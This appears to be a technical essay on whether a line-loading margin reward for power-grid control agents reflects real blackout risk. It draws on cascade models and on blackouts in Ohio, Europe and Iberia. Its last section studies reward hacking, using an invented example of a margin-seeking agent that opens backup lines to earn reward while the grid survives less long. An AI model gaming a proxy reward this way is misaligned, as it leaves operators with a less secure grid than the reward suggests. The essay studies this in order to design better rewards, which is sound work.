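Dobson, Carreras and colleagues (2007), in *Complex systems analysis of series of blackouts*, describe the OPA model, named after the three institutions that developed it. The model begins with a working grid and disconnects lines at random. It recalculates the flows with the DC approximation and adjusts the generators to keep every line within its limit, cutting off customers only when those adjustments aren't enough. Any line that has reached its limit then goes out with a fixed probability. The model repeats the process from the flow calculation until no more lines go out, then records the total load lost.

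To turn many such runs into a single figure, Rezaei, Hines and Eppstein (2014), in *Estimating Cascading Failure Risk with Random Chemistry*, use the formula

risk = Σ Pr(c) × S(c)

where c is a set of initial outages, Pr(c) is its probability and S(c) is the load that customers lose as a result, in megawatts. The sum covers every possible set of outages. This is close to the expected energy not delivered, but it leaves out how long each blackout lasts.

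One of their test cases is a model of the Polish grid with 2,383 buses, 2,896 lines and transformers, and 24.6 gigawatts of demand. They first made it N-1 secure, so only combinations of outages could start a cascade. Of the roughly 4.2 million possible pairs of outages, 540 led to a blackout of at least 5 per cent of the load. With each line out of service for about one hour a year, the risk from large blackouts was 50 kilowatts, which is the average demand they cut off over time.

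Random sampling is slow because most of the outages it draws are harmless. Rezaei and colleagues instead started from a set of 80 outages that together caused a large blackout. They picked random subsets of 40 until one still caused a large blackout, then kept shrinking the set in the same way until five outages remained. They then searched those five for the smallest combination that still caused a large blackout. This method was more than a hundred times faster than random sampling and gave nearly the same risk estimate.

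### Why the largest blackouts dominate

A few very large blackouts can account for most of the risk. Dobson and colleagues examined the energy that customers went without in North American blackouts from 1984 to 1998 and found that the probability of a blackout of size s falls roughly as a power law, s^−α. Published estimates of α range from 1.3 to 2.0 for North America and from 1.8 to 1.9 for China, and are 1.6 for Sweden and New Zealand and 1.7 for Norway.

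If α is 2, blackouts of 1,000 to 10,000 megawatts are a tenth as common as those of 100 to 1,000 megawatts but ten times as large, so both groups contribute equally to the risk. If α is 1.5, the larger group contributes about three times as much. With α at 1.5 and blackout sizes spanning three such tenfold ranges, the largest 7 per cent of blackouts would cause 71 per cent of the lost load.

If failures were independent, the chance of many happening together would shrink exponentially with their number, and very large blackouts would add little to the total risk. In a cascade, each failure makes the next more likely, so large blackouts can account for much of the risk. An agent could therefore prevent nine in ten blackouts and leave most of the risk, if the remaining ones were large cascades.

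### The loading at which failures start to spread

Dobson and colleagues use a simple model, CASCADE, to show how loading affects blackout risk. It has 1,000 identical components, with loads drawn uniformly at random between a minimum and the failure limit of 1. An initial disturbance adds 0.0004 to every load, and each component that fails adds another 0.0004 to all the others.

At an average loading of 0.8, the loads range from 0.6 to 1. One component in a thousand is within 0.0004 of its limit, so each failure causes one more on average. Cascades tend to die out below this critical loading and to grow above it. The last column of the table shows the coded margin reward, averaged over the components before the disturbance.

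| Average loading | Further failures per failure | Chance that nothing fails | Size of cascades | Coded reward per component |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 61% | Large ones extremely rare | 0.59 |
| 0.8 | 1 | 37% | Roughly a power law | 0.35 |
| 0.9 | 2 | 14% | All 1,000 fail in 80% of cases | 0.19 |

The reward puts the three cases in the right order, but it falls smoothly through the critical loading of 0.8. The critical loading also depends on how much load each failure passes on. If the disturbance and each failure added 0.0002 instead of 0.0004, the critical loading would be 0.9. Two systems with an average loading of 0.85 could therefore earn the same reward even though cascades would die out in one and grow in the other.

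Models with real power flows have similar thresholds. In *Critical points and transitions in an electric power transmission model*, Carreras, Lynch and colleagues (2002) ran OPA on an artificial tree-shaped grid with 12 generators and 370 loads, and raised demand evenly everywhere. Lost load grew gradually once demand exceeded generating capacity. At 1.45 times that capacity, several lines reached their limits together and lost load jumped. The jump disappeared when they ran the model with no chance of an overloaded line going out. They also let demand vary at random, with 60,000 cases for each setting, and found that blackout sizes followed a distribution close to a power law near the critical point.

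The tree was designed so that most of its lines would reach their limits together. On the standard 118-bus test grid, lines reached their limits at many different levels of demand, some below the generators' capacity, and each jump was smaller than in the tree. A realistic grid therefore may not have a single critical loading that an agent could learn to stay below.

The most realistic model that Dobson and colleagues cite is a University of Manchester model of a 1,000-bus European grid. It also represents voltage collapse, unstable generators and emergency disconnection of customers, and the average blackout size still rises sharply beyond a certain loading. A 3,357-bus model from Carnegie Mellon University also had a sharp threshold, but in a 179-bus model of the western North American grid the increase was more gradual.

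### More margin but less security

These experiments raise loadings across the whole grid, but an agent mostly redistributes power while demand stays the same. This redistribution can improve the total margin while making the grid less secure.

Suppose a city draws 2,000 megawatts from two power stations. Station A sends 600 megawatts over two parallel lines and station B sends 1,400 over four, and every line has a limit of 500 megawatts. Station A's lines are loaded to 0.6 of their limit and station B's to 0.7, so A's have more margin. But if one of A's lines goes out, the other must carry all 600 megawatts, which is 1.2 times its limit. If one of B's lines goes out, the other three are loaded to about 0.93 of theirs.

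A set of n identical parallel lines can lose one without an overload if each carries no more than 1 − 1/n of its capacity. This limit is 0.5 for two lines, 0.67 for three and 0.75 for four. An operator could meet this condition on both routes by moving 100 megawatts of production from station A to station B.

| | Before redispatch | After redispatch |
|---|---|---|
| Loading of A's two lines | 0.60 | 0.50 |
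| Loading of B's four lines | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| Highest loading after one outage | 1.20 | 1.00 |
| Coded reward | 3.32 | 3.25 |
| Maximum-loading reward | 1.30 | 1.25 |
| Documented form | 0.68 | 0.75 |
| Expected lost load | 137 kW | 0.12 kW |

The last row is based on the assumptions that each line is out for one hour a year, that outages are independent, that nobody relieves an overload in time, and that the city loses only the power it can no longer receive. Under these assumptions, the redispatch cuts the risk by a factor of more than a thousand, but the coded and maximum-loading rewards both fall. The documented form rises, but only because it gives a higher reward when loadings are uneven.

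An experienced operator might relieve the overloaded line in time, which would make the difference in risk much smaller. The time available depends on the model. In Grid2Op, a line at 150 per cent of its limit can normally stay in service for ten minutes, but in the simulator that Rezaei and colleagues used, it goes out after five seconds.

Planners sometimes use a fixed loading limit as a rough substitute for checking every outage. In *Cascading Failures and Critical Infrastructures in Future Renewable European Power Systems*, Titz, Kaiser and colleagues (2026) first planned generation with every line below 70 per cent of its rating. Because this rule is only an approximation, they then replaced it with explicit limits on the flows after each outage. In the example above, 70 per cent is low enough for four parallel lines but not for two.

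### When risk falls as demand rises

Even among N-1 secure grids, blackout risk can be lower at higher demand. Rezaei and colleagues studied this on RTS-96, a standard test grid with 73 buses, 120 lines and transformers, and 8,550 megawatts of demand. They varied demand from 50 to 119 per cent of its normal level and calculated the cheapest N-1 secure generation plan each time. The risk from the largest blackouts peaked at about 70 per cent of normal demand and fell considerably at higher demand.

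This happened because the cheapest stations, which could supply most of the power at moderate demand, were far from the customers, so their power filled important long-distance lines. At higher demand, more expensive stations near the customers also had to run, so less power travelled over those lines.

Rezaei and colleagues checked this by taking the generation plan for 119 per cent and scaling all production and demand down together. Risk was then much lower and rose steadily with demand, but the plan cost more. On the Polish grid, with the cheapest secure plan, risk fell somewhat as demand rose from 100 to 110 per cent. The further fall above 110 per cent is less surprising, because the plan then had to cut off a little load in advance.

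Demand can be a poor guide to blackout risk even when the loading of certain lines is a good one. On both grids, the total flow on the 5 per cent of lines whose failure mattered most followed roughly the same pattern as the risk. Rezaei and colleagues don't report how much margin the other lines had, so it isn't clear whether a sum over all lines would have followed it too.

The coded reward weights every line equally, but blackout risk is unevenly distributed. In the Polish model, outages that included one particular line or transformer accounted for 29 per cent of the risk, and halving the failure probabilities of three components reduced the total by a third. On that grid, each of the three would contribute at most one point out of 2,896 to the coded reward. Their importance comes from how often they start a cascade, not from their loading alone, so a designer couldn't identify them by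 looking for the most heavily loaded lines.

*Cascading Contingency Analysis of Modern Power Systems Using a Stochastic Hybrid Systems Framework* (November 2026) similarly found that risk on a 39-bus grid depended strongly on which outage came first and on the path the cascade took.

In *Cascading Contingency Analysis of Modern Power Systems Using a Stochastic Hybrid Systems* (2026), some initial outages had little effect on customers, while others led to extensive cascades.

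### Opening lines to prevent overloads

Topology actions can replace one kind of risk with another. In the RTE-funded study *Risk-based approach to the Optimal Transmission Switching problem*, Jeanson and Tindemans (2025) used an optimization program to choose which lines to open on the standard 14-bus grid. The program minimized the expected loss of load, treating all outages as equally likely, while ensuring that no single outage would overload a line.

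No line was overloaded at the start, but 4 of the 20 possible outages would have overloaded the same line. Opening three lines prevented these overloads in the north of the grid but shifted power in the south, where another outage would now cause an overload. The program's solution was to open five lines, after which no outage caused an overload. However, eight outages cut off at least one bus, and the average outage cut off 6.7 per cent of demand.

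Jeanson and Tindemans consider this acceptable in some local parts of a transmission grid, because an overload can destroy equipment or kill someone, while a small blackout has known limits. They don't estimate how much load would have been lost to the original overloads, so we can't tell from their study whether total blackout risk rose or fell. The coded reward wouldn't help answer that question, since it gives the five open lines full points and deducts nothing for the lost backup.

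Measuring what happens after a fault partly avoids this problem. *Counterfactual Screening of Rare Secondary Overloads in Power Grids* (2026) defines risk as the probability that the total time lines spend above their limits after a fault, summed across lines, exceeds a set number of seconds. Idle lines add nothing to this total, so they can't hide an overload as they do in the margin reward. But this measure counts a slight overload the same as a severe one of equal length, and customers can lose power without any overload, as in the 14-bus example.

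### The same loadings with different blackouts

Line loadings also don't show what happens once a cascade has split the grid. Titz and colleagues modeled such cascades for continental Europe on a simplified grid with 600 nodes and 1,042 connections. They started from N-1 secure states and simulated about 1.1 billion double outages for each of several levels of carbon emissions. They removed overloaded lines until the flows were within limits or the grid split.

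When an area separates, its production and consumption no longer match, and its frequency starts to change at the rate

rate = 50 Hz × imbalance / (2 × rotational energy)

Rotational energy is the energy stored in spinning generators and motors, and it slows changes in the grid's frequency. Titz and colleagues assume that an area blacks out if its frequency changes by more than 1 hertz per second after the grid splits. If an area loses 10 gigawatts of imports and has 400 gigawatt-seconds of rotational energy, its frequency falls by 0.63 hertz per second and it survives. With 200 gigawatt-seconds, its frequency falls by 1.25 hertz per second and it blacks out, even if the line loadings before the split were the same in both cases.

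Wind and solar plants provide little rotational energy. In the scenario with no carbon emissions, blackouts after a double outage were about ten times as common as in a scenario close to today's system, and those that cut off at least 80 per cent of the load were about a hundred times as common. Maximum overall grid use, measured by multiplying each line's flow by its length, was only 17 per cent higher. Some of the extra risk came from longer and more variable power transfers, but much of it came from the loss of rotational energy, which a reward based on margins does not encourage an agent to preserve.

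The study also supports keeping spare capacity, if it is in the right place. With emissions at 20 per cent of their 1990 level, adding twelve lines brought the number of the most severe blackouts back to the present-day figure. This worked because the researchers left the generation plan unchanged and kept the new capacity in reserve. They warn that the grid might be no safer if electricity traders used that capacity for longer transfers instead.

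### Fewer small blackouts but more large ones

Over several years, a grid's margins also depend on how its owners respond to blackouts. Dobson and colleagues describe a version of OPA in which demand grows slowly and the model slightly raises the limits of the lines involved after each blackout. Small margins lead to more blackouts and therefore more upgrades, but once margins are large there are few upgrades, and growing demand uses up the spare capacity. In one of their runs, the average line loading settled at about 70 per cent.

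They then changed the model so that overloaded lines stayed in service whenever fewer than ten were overloaded, as if operators had become very good at fixing small problems. On the 118-bus grid, small outages became less common, as expected, but large ones became more common after the grid had adjusted over the long term. This is probably because small failures no longer prompted upgrades, so the grid had less spare capacity when a large disturbance came. Dobson and colleagues compare this to putting out small forest fires, which lets brush build up that can fuel a much larger one.

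An agent that reliably fixes small overloads could have the same effect, whether its designers rewarded it for margins or for survival. The effect would not appear in a four-week episode, because it depends on years of growth and investment. It also depends on upgrades following blackouts. Dobson and colleagues acknowledge that engineers also respond to near misses and simulated blackouts, though less strongly. The effect would probably be weaker if a grid's owners considered an upgrade each time the agent fixed an overload.

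### How far to trust the models

Modellers are cautious about these results. *Benchmarking and validation of cascading failure analysis tools* (2016), by a working group of the engineering association IEEE, calls the available models and tools "difficult to verify". One reason is a lack of data. *Benefits and Challenges of Dynamic Modelling of Cascading Failures in Power Systems* (2022) says that complete records of blackouts are rare, partly because of confidentiality, and that nobody knows whether adjusting a model to reproduce one past blackout makes it better at predicting others.

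Researchers often check whether a model produces the right distribution of blackout sizes. *Validating the OPA cascading blackout model on a 19402 bus transmission network*, by Carreras, Reynolds-Barredo and colleagues, applies OPA to a detailed model of western North America, which is much larger than the small test grids. But a realistic distribution is weak evidence that a model has the right mechanism, because very different mechanisms can produce a power law. *Scale-free cascading failures* (2024) discusses one possible explanation, that blackout sizes follow a power law because city sizes do. If that explanation is correct, a power law doesn't show that a grid is near a critical loading.

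The distribution of blackout sizes can also depend on a minor programming choice, whether the model disconnects overloaded lines one at a time or all at once. *Distribution of blackouts in the power grid* (2020) compares the two. Large blackouts were considerably smaller and less likely when lines were disconnected one at a time, since each outage can relieve other lines before they go out. Titz and colleagues disconnect all overloaded lines at once, which may make their cascades too severe. Grid2Op does the same with lines that have exceeded its limits.

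Many of the models also leave out important causes of blackouts. The simulator that Rezaei and colleagues used does not model voltage collapse, generator instability or faulty protective equipment, and they treat initial outages as independent, although a storm can take out several lines at once. Including these factors could change the finding that risk fell at higher demand, for example because high demand can also lower voltages.

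Failure probabilities estimated by different simulators can differ so much that *Failure Probability Constrained AC Optimal Power Flow* (2020) cautions against comparing their absolute values. A researcher testing whether a margin-trained agent leaves the grid at lower risk than a survival-trained one would do better to run both agents' grid states through the same cascade model, then repeat the comparison in a model with different assumptions. If the two models rank the agents differently, neither model's risk estimates are a sound basis for choosing between the agents.

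## What line loadings showed before real blackouts

Investigators have published line loadings for some blackouts, and the coded formula gives each loading a score. On 14 August 2003, a blackout spread from northern Ohio across the north-eastern United States and Ontario. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force found that three 345-kilovolt lines had failed in the hour or so before it spread, all while carrying current within their emergency ratings. An emergency rating is the current a line may carry for a limited time, often higher than the normal rating for routine use.

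| Line | Time of final trip | Share of emergency rating | Coded score just before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harding-Chamberlin | 15:05 | 44% | 0.81 |
| Hanna-Juniper | 15:32 | 88% | 0.23 |
| Star-South Canton | 15:41 | 93% | 0.14 |

### Trees under lines within their ratings

All three lines short-circuited through trees, and the investigators blamed overgrowth, not excessive sag. Where Harding-Chamberlin failed, the wire hung 14.2 metres above the ground, and what remained of the felled tree measured 12.8 metres. At 44 per cent of its rating, the wire would have stayed at a safe temperature even in still air. Star-South Canton first touched a tree at 14:27, when its load was less than 55 per cent of its emergency rating, which gives a coded score of about 0.7 or more. The contact burned away the branches, so the line came back into service.

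FirstEnergy, the local utility, had calculated many of its summer emergency ratings for a wind of 1.9 metres per second, but after 15:00 the wind in parts of the Akron area was below 0.6 metres per second. If the weaker wind had reduced the safe current by a fifth, Hanna-Juniper would have been at 110 per cent of its real limit and its coded score would have been zero. But the ratings of many FirstEnergy lines were based on the limits of the equipment at their ends, so some wires could safely have carried more current than their ratings allowed.

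Even with accurate ratings, a designer would have to choose between the normal and emergency ratings. When Hanna-Juniper failed, the loading of Star-South Canton jumped from 82 to 120 per cent of its normal rating and stayed there for about ten minutes, still below its emergency rating. An agent with the usual activation threshold of 0.95 would have responded to this line if its designer had entered the normal rating, but none of the three lines would have reached the threshold under the emergency ratings.

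Margins also showed little sign that the grid had lost N-1 security. In the investigators' model, before the Harding-Chamberlin line failed, no single outage would have broken an emergency limit. After it failed, losing the Hanna-Juniper line would have overloaded another line, and losing a unit at the Perry nuclear plant would have overloaded two. Yet every line in the model stayed within its normal rating for 26 minutes after the Harding-Chamberlin failure.

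An automated agent might still have helped. FirstEnergy's alarm software failed at about 14:14 and its operators didn't realise that the lines were out, but its control system was still collecting mostly valid measurements. By the time the loadings looked serious, however, the remedies were drastic. The investigators concluded that changing generation alone would not have removed the later overloads, but that cutting 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron could have averted the wider blackout. An agent trained under Grid2Op's game-over rule would have learned to avoid such cuts.

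Loadings became much more informative after 15:41. With the three lines out, another 345-kilovolt line (Sammis-Star) and five 138-kilovolt lines were overloaded. One of the 138-kilovolt lines reached 160 to 180 per cent of its normal rating before it failed. Each of the three lost lines would have gone from its score in the table to a full point, adding about 1.8 points to the coded total. If the six overloaded lines had started the afternoon at 0.6 of their limits, they would have lost 3.8 points together, so the total for these nine lines would still have fallen.

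The Sammis-Star line disconnected at 16:05, when it was loaded above 120 per cent of its rating, and the investigators treat its loss as the start of the wider cascade. Its protective relay divided the voltage by the current, and the result was so low that the relay reacted as if there were a short circuit. Low voltage, which line loading doesn't measure, therefore contributed to the trip along with high current.

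### Disturbances in which overloads mattered

In the European disturbance of 4 November 2006, a line was overloaded before the first unplanned outage. According to the German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, the operator E.ON Netz had switched off a line so that a cruise ship could pass safely. The line between Landesbergen and Wehrendorf then became overloaded and disconnected, and others failed in a cascade across Europe. ERGEG, a group of European energy regulators, reports that the grid split into three areas.

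Energy Policy Research Group (2024) gives a chronology of the decisions. E.ON Netz judged from experience, without an N-1 calculation, that switching off the line was safe, but later analysis showed that it wasn't. E.ON Netz switched the line off at 21:38. About half an hour later, the neighbouring operator RWE reported a high current on the Landesbergen-Wehrendorf line. E.ON Netz joined two busbars, expecting this to lower the current by 80 amperes, but the current rose.

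Learning agents take topology actions like this one, and a simulation beforehand might have shown that it would backfire. doc.surf's *2006 European blackout*, a secondary account, puts the current at 1,900 amperes against RWE's limit of 1,800, a loading of 1.06. Even if the switch had worked, the line would still have been slightly overloaded and its coded score would have stayed at zero. The reward would have reflected this overload a few minutes before the line failed. But it would have given a full point to the line that E.ON Netz had switched off, and it would not have reflected the lack of N-1 security since 21:38.

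The line's limit was also unclear. The European grid operators' *Interim Report* (2006) says that the protection devices at the line's two ends had different settings and that E.ON Netz paid no specific attention to this difference, although the flow was very high. The margin reward uses a single limit for each line, so its designer would have had to know which setting would disconnect this line first.

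When the European grid split in two on 8 January 2021, the first component to overload was a switch rather than a line. *System separation in the Continental Europe Synchronous Area on 8 January 2021* (2021), by ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission operators, traces the split to a busbar coupler at Ernestinovo in Croatia. The coupler, which joined two busbars in a substation, disconnected because it was carrying too much current. According to Modern Power Systems, this left the lines to the north-west on one busbar and those to the south-east on the other, so power shifted to neighbouring lines. Lines then disconnected as well, and the grid separated. *The systems and processes worked correctly* (Bos, 2021) reports that operators rejoined the two parts after about an hour.

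The margin reward would have missed the initial overload because it adds up scores for lines, not couplers. It would have registered any overloads on the neighbouring lines, though the cascade may have been too fast for an agent to act. The coupler's trip also had the same effect as a substation split, which can relieve or cause an overload depending on the state of the grid.

The blackout of 21 June 2024 in south-eastern Europe began much like the one in Ohio, with short circuits caused by vegetation too close to two power lines (ENTSO-E, 2025). The first line, in Montenegro, failed at 12:09 (New Power, *Vegetation below overhead lines caused summer 2024 blackout in SE Europe*, 2025). A second critical line failed 13 minutes later, according to the Montenegrin operator CGES (*ENTSO-e publishes final report on the June 21. 2024. Incident*, 2025). ACER, the agency of EU energy regulators,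 puts the incident at 12:24 and describes a voltage collapse followed by a total blackout in the affected area.

Balkan Green Energy News' *Cascading power grid failure causes blackout in BiH, Montenegro, Albania, Dalmatia* (2024) reported overloads on important lines between countries. A margin reward would have fallen as the load on those lines rose, reflecting part of the problem. But line loadings couldn't have revealed the vegetation behind the line faults beforehand. In a simulator with five-minute steps, an agent would have had two or three decisions between the first and second faults, and perhaps none between the second fault and the collapse.

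### Why lightly loaded lines raise voltage

Overloads and low voltage often occur together, but a grid can also fail because its voltage is too high. Large line-loading margins can contribute to high voltage through reactive power, which is energy that flows back and forth as the electric and magnetic fields around the equipment build up and collapse. Reactive power does no useful work over a full cycle, but it affects the voltage.

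*The 2025 Iberian Blackout* (Bialek, 2026) explains the convention that capacitance "produces" reactive power, which raises voltage, and inductance "consumes" it, which lowers voltage. A transmission line's capacitance produces a nearly constant amount, because it depends on the voltage, which barely changes. Its inductance consumes an amount that grows with the square of the current. A line therefore consumes more reactive power than it produces when heavily loaded, and can produce more than it consumes when lightly loaded.

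In the simplified line model that Albustami and Taha (2025), in *The Iberian Blackout*, use, the net reactive power a line supplies to the grid is approximately

net output = BV² − XI²

where V is the voltage, I is the current, X is the reactance and B measures the line's capacitance. The current is the loading x times the limit L, so we can rewrite this in terms of the coded score, 1 − x²:

net output = BV² − XL² + XL² × coded score

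If the voltage is steady and the line is in service and not overloaded, only the last term changes, so the line's coded score and its net reactive output rise and fall together. When an agent gains reward by lowering the current on a line, it also makes that line raise the voltage.

Suppose three identical parallel lines supply a city. Each produces 100 megavars, a unit of reactive power, through its capacitance, and would consume 500 at its thermal limit. One line is out of service and the other two are loaded to 0.45 of their limits, where they consume about as much reactive power as they produce. The operator then reconnects the third line, and all three are now loaded to 0.3 of their limits.

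| | Two lines in service | Three lines in service |
|---|---|---|
| Loading of each connected line | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Reactive power produced | 200 megavars | 300 megavars |
| Reactive power consumed | 202.5 megavars | 135 megavars |
| Net output | −2.5 megavars | 165 megavars |
| Coded reward | 2.60 | 2.73 |

The reconnected line adds 100 megavars through its own capacitance, and spreading the same current over more lines adds the other 67.5. Bialek notes that operators often switch off some lines at night so that the rest carry more current and consume more reactive power.

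The extra output is useful when voltage is too low, as it was in Ohio. The U.S.-Canada investigators calculated that cutting 500 megawatts of demand before 15:41 would have raised the voltage at the Star substation from 91.7 to 95.6 per cent of its nominal value and lowered the loading of the Star-South Canton line. But larger margins conflict with healthy voltage when voltage is already high and there isn't enough equipment available to absorb the extra output.

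### The overvoltage cascade of 28 April 2025

This conflict arose in Spain on 28 April 2025, when continental Spain and Portugal blacked out at 12:33 pm. According to Bialek, 55 million people lost power. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout*, which summarises the final report of its expert panel, attributes the event to many interacting factors and calls it the first of its kind.

Wind and solar plants were producing about 70 per cent of Spain's electricity. Most ran at a fixed power factor, so they consumed reactive power in proportion to the electricity they produced, whatever the voltage. Only ten conventional power stations were actively controlling voltage, fewer than usual, and several consumed less reactive power than the grid operator had requested.

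About half an hour before the blackout, power and voltage began to oscillate. To stop this, operators reconnected 10 transmission lines according to Bialek, or 11 according to *Effect of Transmission Line Switching on Damping of Interarea Modes* (Venkatasubramanian, Menuka and colleagues, 2026). The operators also reduced exports to France and disconnected some shunt reactors, which are coils that consume reactive power.

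The oscillations stopped, but the measures raised the voltage. The reconnected lines had the effect described above, lower exports reduced the current on lines across Spain, and the disconnected reactors no longer absorbed reactive power. Grid Strategies notes that voltage had been low during the oscillations and quotes the Spanish operator as explaining that it had to be raised to correct them. The panel's press briefing, ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), says the voltage was still within its operating range afterwards.

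The final sequence took less than a minute and a half:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:00 to 12:32:48 | Large wind and solar plants reduce output by about 500 megawatts and consume about 100 megavars less |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects plants that were producing 355 megawatts and consuming 165 megavars |
| 12:33:16 | Plants producing 727 megawatts disconnect near Badajoz |
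| 12:33:17 | Plants producing 928 megawatts disconnect in several provinces |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal begin to fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnect |
| 12:33:24 | The remaining direct-current links to France disconnect |

Each plant that disconnected stopped consuming reactive power, and the lines that had carried its output consumed less because they had less current on them. Both effects raised the voltage, which caused more plants to disconnect. Automatic equipment cut off customers to correct the shortage of generation. Bialek explains that this raised the voltage further, because those customers had been consuming reactive power and their demand had kept current on the lines. Later analysis found that blocking these cuts wouldn't have prevented the blackout.

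As with the Ohio lines, the official limit did not reliably predict when equipment would disconnect. Albustami and Taha cite a transmission voltage of 417.9 kilovolts at Granada just before the trip, well below Spain's upper limit of 435. Protective relays often measured the voltage inside a plant or its local network, where it could be higher, and some were set to trip below the required level.

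EPRI (2025), an electricity research institute, says that regional solar generation leaves Spain's 400-kilovolt grid "very lightly loaded". ENTSO-E's briefing lists lower line loading among the causes of the voltage rise, both after the response to the oscillations and in the final minutes before the blackout. Neither source gives the individual line loadings needed to calculate the coded reward, and some lines from the solar plants in the south-west may have been quite heavily loaded.

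The direction of change in the margin reward is clearer than its level. Reconnecting lines and exporting less would probably have raised the reward over the half hour before the blackout, while the grid was losing its ability to cope with high voltage. The reward might have fallen in the last few seconds if Spain drew more power over the lines from France, but the cascade after the Granada trip lasted 27 seconds, so it would have fitted within one simulator step.

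An agent that monitored voltage would also have needed equipment it could control. About 58 per cent of Spain's shunt reactor capacity was in service at 12:32, and staff had to connect the rest manually, which took too long. Responsibility for the poor voltage control is still in dispute. Bialek reports that the Spanish regulator opened investigations into the grid operator and large power companies in April 2026 and had not finished them by August.

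### Stopping oscillations by connecting lines

The Spanish operators' decision to reconnect lines was standard practice. Generators in distant parts of a grid can swing against each other like weights joined by springs, and stronger connections usually make these swings die away faster. Damping is a measure of how quickly the swings die away, and when it is negative, they grow.

Venkatasubramanian and colleagues estimate that in Spain the damping rose from near zero to about 6 per cent during the first oscillation and 4 per cent during the second. They report that in western North America on 10 August 1996 the damping instead fell from about 8 to 2 per cent, after one line sagged into a tree and a relay then mistakenly disconnected another. Later, power swings on the lines between Oregon and California grew from 25 to 1,600 megawatts in about seventy seconds before the grid blacked out.

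In a model of the grid that includes the three Oregon-California lines, damping was 4.8 per cent with all three in service. Removing either of two lines on its own reduced damping to about 2 per cent, but removing only the third reduced it to −4.1 per cent. The margin reward would have given that third line no special weight.

Loading also seems to have some effect in their newer models, which represent two times on 2 April 2026. Power transfers from Oregon to California rose from 1,837 megawatts at 5 p.m. to 4,726 at 10 p.m., while damping fell from 8.6 to 7.6 per cent. Opening two 500-kilovolt lines in California lowered damping by 1.4 points in the 5 p.m. model and 1.2 points in the 10 p.m. model. In these two snapshots, losing the lines lowered damping slightly more than transferring two and a half times as much power did, although other conditions may also have changed during those five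 hours.

### Sorting blackouts by cause

These events are too few and too unusual to show how often large disturbances begin with overloads, voltage problems, faulty protection or weather. A count of more events would also depend on how investigators classified each one. They could list the 2003 blackout under vegetation, failed software, missing N-1 analysis or overload. CGES lists seven direct causes for the 2024 blackout, and ENTSO-E's panel rejects the idea of a single root cause for the Iberian one.

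Balkan Green Energy News reported in April 2026 that high voltage had caused a blackout outside Spain too, in North Macedonia, according to another ENTSO-E investigation. Bialek expects the rapid replacement of conventional power stations with wind and solar plants to create more problems that engineers don't yet understand, so how often each cause has led to blackouts in the past may be a poor guide to the future.

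Overloads contributed to the disturbances of 2003, 2006, 2021 and 2024, and an agent that kept lines well below their limits might have slowed or stopped parts of them. That is a good reason to include margins in a reward. But margins measure only the risk from overloads, and in Spain the actions that increased margins also helped to raise the voltage.

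## Tests for a misaligned proxy and results from other infrastructure

A reward that leaves out voltage can still be safe to train on if agents that collect more of it also have fewer blackouts. Researchers who study misaligned proxies have turned this condition into formal tests. The tests compare different sets of policies, so whether the margin reward passes can depend on the set.

The table describes four policies for a 20-line grid over a four-week episode of 8,064 steps. The numbers are invented, except for the 847 steps that the do-nothing policy lasts, which come from Zetto and colleagues.

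| Policy | Coded reward per step survived | Average steps survived | Margin return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 12 | 847 | 10,164 |
| Cautious: relieves overloads and keeps backup lines in service | 13 | 7,900 | 102,700 |
| Margin-seeking: opens backup lines wherever this raises the reward | 15 | 7,000 | 105,000 |
| Far-sighted: relieves lines early and keeps backup lines in service | 14 | 8,064 | 112,896 |

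### Policies ranked in opposite order

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a proxy and a true reward "hackable" if there are two policies, π and π′, for which

proxy return of π < proxy return of π′, but true return of π > true return of π′

If the true reward is survival, the margin reward is hackable. The margin-seeking policy earns 2,300 more points than the cautious one but survives 900 fewer steps, or about three days.

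If the margin-seeking policy is excluded, margin return and survival rank the other three policies in the same order. This agreement holds only if the agent can't mix policies. Suppose that in each episode it follows the far-sighted policy with a probability of 94 per cent and otherwise does nothing. On average it earns 106,732 points and survives 7,631 steps, which is a higher margin return than the cautious policy's but a shorter survival time.

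Skalse and colleagues use a coin toss like this in a general proof. A coin weighted at 90 per cent matches the cautious policy's margin return, and one weighted at 98 per cent matches its survival. At any weight in between, the two rewards rank the coin-toss policy and the cautious policy in opposite order. This can be avoided only if the two matching weights are equal for every policy, in which case both rewards rank all policies identically. They prove a similar result for policies that randomise at each step instead of once at the start. If the agent can use any such policy, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks them all as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards gives every policy the same score.

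Almost every useful proxy therefore fails the test. Even survival fails if the true objective is low blackout risk, because survival ignores the size of a blackout. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is strict and that a hackable reward is "far from a guarantee of hacking". The test is more informative when applied to a short list of policies that an agent might realistically learn. Skalse and colleagues prove that, for any finite list of policies that behave differently, there is a proxy that gives equal scores to some policies the true reward scores differently, but never reverses the true reward's ranking of any two.

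An example with a cleaning robot shows what a proxy can safely leave out. The robot can clean any combination of three equally valuable rooms. A proxy that counts two of the rooms is unhackable, but one that counts a single room is hackable because it ranks cleaning that room above cleaning the other two. In this example, a proxy is unhackable only if everything it leaves out matters no more in total than any single thing it counts. The margin reward doesn't meet this condition, because losing a backup line can matter far more than slightly lowering the loading on another line.

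### Doing worse than a reference policy

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, consider that definition too restrictive and instead compare the trained agent with a reference policy, such as ordinary human behaviour. They require the proxy to correlate positively with the true reward over the states and actions the reference policy visits. Reward hacking then occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy has a lower true return than the reference policy.

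None of the other policies in the table counts as reward hacking when the do-nothing policy is the reference, but the margin-seeking policy does when the cautious policy is the reference. An agent that fully maximised the margin return would choose the far-sighted policy, which also survives longest. By this definition, the margin reward is therefore safe if training can produce the far-sighted policy, and unsafe if the margin-seeking policy is the best it can produce.

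Grid researchers usually compare their agents with one that does nothing, which is an easy test to pass. The margin-trained agents of van der Sar and colleagues would pass it but would fail if compared with the greedy search in the same study.

The correlation requirement is also easier to meet than it looks. Suppose the true reward is 1 for each step that the grid is running and 0 after a blackout. If the cautious policy's margin reward has a standard deviation of 2 points while the grid is running, its correlation with the true reward is 0.68. All of this correlation comes from the steps after a blackout, when both rewards are zero. While the grid is running, the true reward is always 1, so shuffling the margin rewards among those steps would not change the correlation.

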